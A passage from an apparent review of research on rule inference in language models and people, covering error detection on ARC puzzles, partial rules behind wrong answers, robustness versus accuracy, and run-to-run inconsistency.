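| Valid, public puzzles | 5.1 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| One patch recoloured, public puzzles | 6.5 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| Human error, public puzzles | 8.2 | 16.4 | 20.7 |
| Valid, new puzzles | 16.7 | 22.9 | 4.9 |
| Human error, new puzzles | 47.2 | 60.4 | 65.0 |

On the public puzzles, these models caught more than nine in ten random recolourings. They were worse at catching human errors, which often come from applying a related but incorrect rule, and on new puzzles they accepted about half or more of these errors. In theory, too, random errors are easier to catch than errors that follow a rival rule. But this test is easier than inferring a rule from corrupted examples, because the models had a separate set of examples that were all correct.

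Beger and colleagues also report that models "frequently contradict" rules they have correctly written as programs. On the public puzzles, when a model's program was right but its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed 21% of the time. A low figure is almost guaranteed, because a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer. The model also took each test in a new conversation, where it had to infer the rule again without its program. It may have inferred a different rule the second time instead of misapplying the first.

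A follow-up on 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests supports this distinction. When the team repeated the tests in fresh conversations with new material, GPT-5.4 failed at least one of ten repeats on 15 of the puzzles. The correct programs it had already written still gave the same verdict on up to 10,000 further examples.

### Partial rules in people and models

People also settle on rules that don't fit all the evidence. In one ARC puzzle, the least common shape should turn red. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red instead, which fits the first two examples but not the third. A learner who accepts this rule has to overlook a correct example, as does one who infers "remove the third number" in the list task.

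LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for such rules behind thousands of wrong answers. They started with a correct program for each puzzle and had a language model change a few lines. They kept the altered programs that reproduced one of the wrong grids, allowing a cell or two of difference on larger grids. These programs accounted for 49% of the human errors they studied and 51–63% of those from two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

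They then ran the altered programs on the seen examples. Among the human errors they could reproduce, 20.9% followed a rule that fitted some of the examples and 1.7% followed a rule that fitted all of them. On the puzzles that people and models both sometimes got wrong, the figures were 20.2% and 3.0% for GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, and 40.0% and 6.7% for the more accurate Qwen3.5-27B. Most of the reproduced errors came from rules that fitted none of the examples, but Qwen3.5-27B's errors more often came from rules that fitted at least some.

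People's partial rules fitted the first examples more often than the last ones. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people may stop checking once a rule seems good enough, but they note that puzzle designers may also put the simpler examples first. Among the models, only GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort showed a similar pattern. In both people and models, the programs behind the errors were shorter than the correct ones, even after allowing for the method's tendency to shorten them. More reasoning effort reduced this simplification in GPT-OSS-120B.

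The method could replace lines but not add them, so it would tend to miss wrong rules that add an exception to the correct one, which is the mistake a corrupted example is likely to cause. It also searched only near the correct program, which may help explain why it found so few wrong rules that fit every example, when o3 produced so many on ConceptARC.

People and models can behave similarly without inferring rules in the same way. Loo and colleagues tested language models on invented adjectives with hidden meanings such as "same shape as a yellow object". A blue circle can fit this description in one set of objects and not in another, so a learner can't just copy the label of the most similar object. The language models matched people's learning at least as well as Bayesian models did, but the two kinds of model appeared to infer different rules. Loo and colleagues conclude that the language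 models are probably not just carrying out the Bayesian calculation in another form.

### Robustness and competence

If brittleness is a sign of partial mastery, it should fade as models improve. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They gave nine models questions from six datasets, with each question in 24 versions that varied such things as the wording, the examples in the prompt or the addition of random characters. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to every version. Differences in accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, where every model scored 95–97%, the models were robust on 81–94% of questions.

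Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 33–54%, but that range holds only if every question is equally hard. Suppose a model always gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses between two answers on the other ten. Its accuracy is 95% and it is robust on at least 90% of questions, while the same chance calculation gives 29%. A model may therefore beat that level only because some questions are easy. Robustness also depends on more than accuracy, since two OpenAI models whose accuracy differed by one point on a reading test were robust on 78% and 56% of its questions.

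Their changes also preserve the meaning of the question, and they say that their conclusions may not extend to changes that don't. They may therefore not apply to corrupted examples, which alter the evidence. In the operator puzzles of Jiao and colleagues, a Qwen model was nearly perfect with clean examples, but one bad example still misled it. A stronger model might have been harder to mislead.

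A brittle model may still infer rules, because one bad example can mislead even a perfect reasoner that trusts every example. A model that only imitates similar examples would make mistakes only on questions close to the bad example, so it could seem less brittle. The experiments with clean examples are better evidence, and they suggest that models can infer rules, though not well. Copying can't easily explain why scores in most of the text games rose as the examples became sufficient to determine the rule, or how GPT-5.4 wrote programs that passed thousands of further tests.

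Some of the weakness is inconsistency between runs on the same problems. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the same 48 clean test cases three times, the outcome differed between any two runs on about one case in eight. GPT-5.4 passed all five PotARCin tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both, so the outcome changed on a fifth of the 400 puzzles. The examples shown to the models were correct in both experiments, so these figures give some indication of how much results vary without corruption, a baseline the consistency scores lack.
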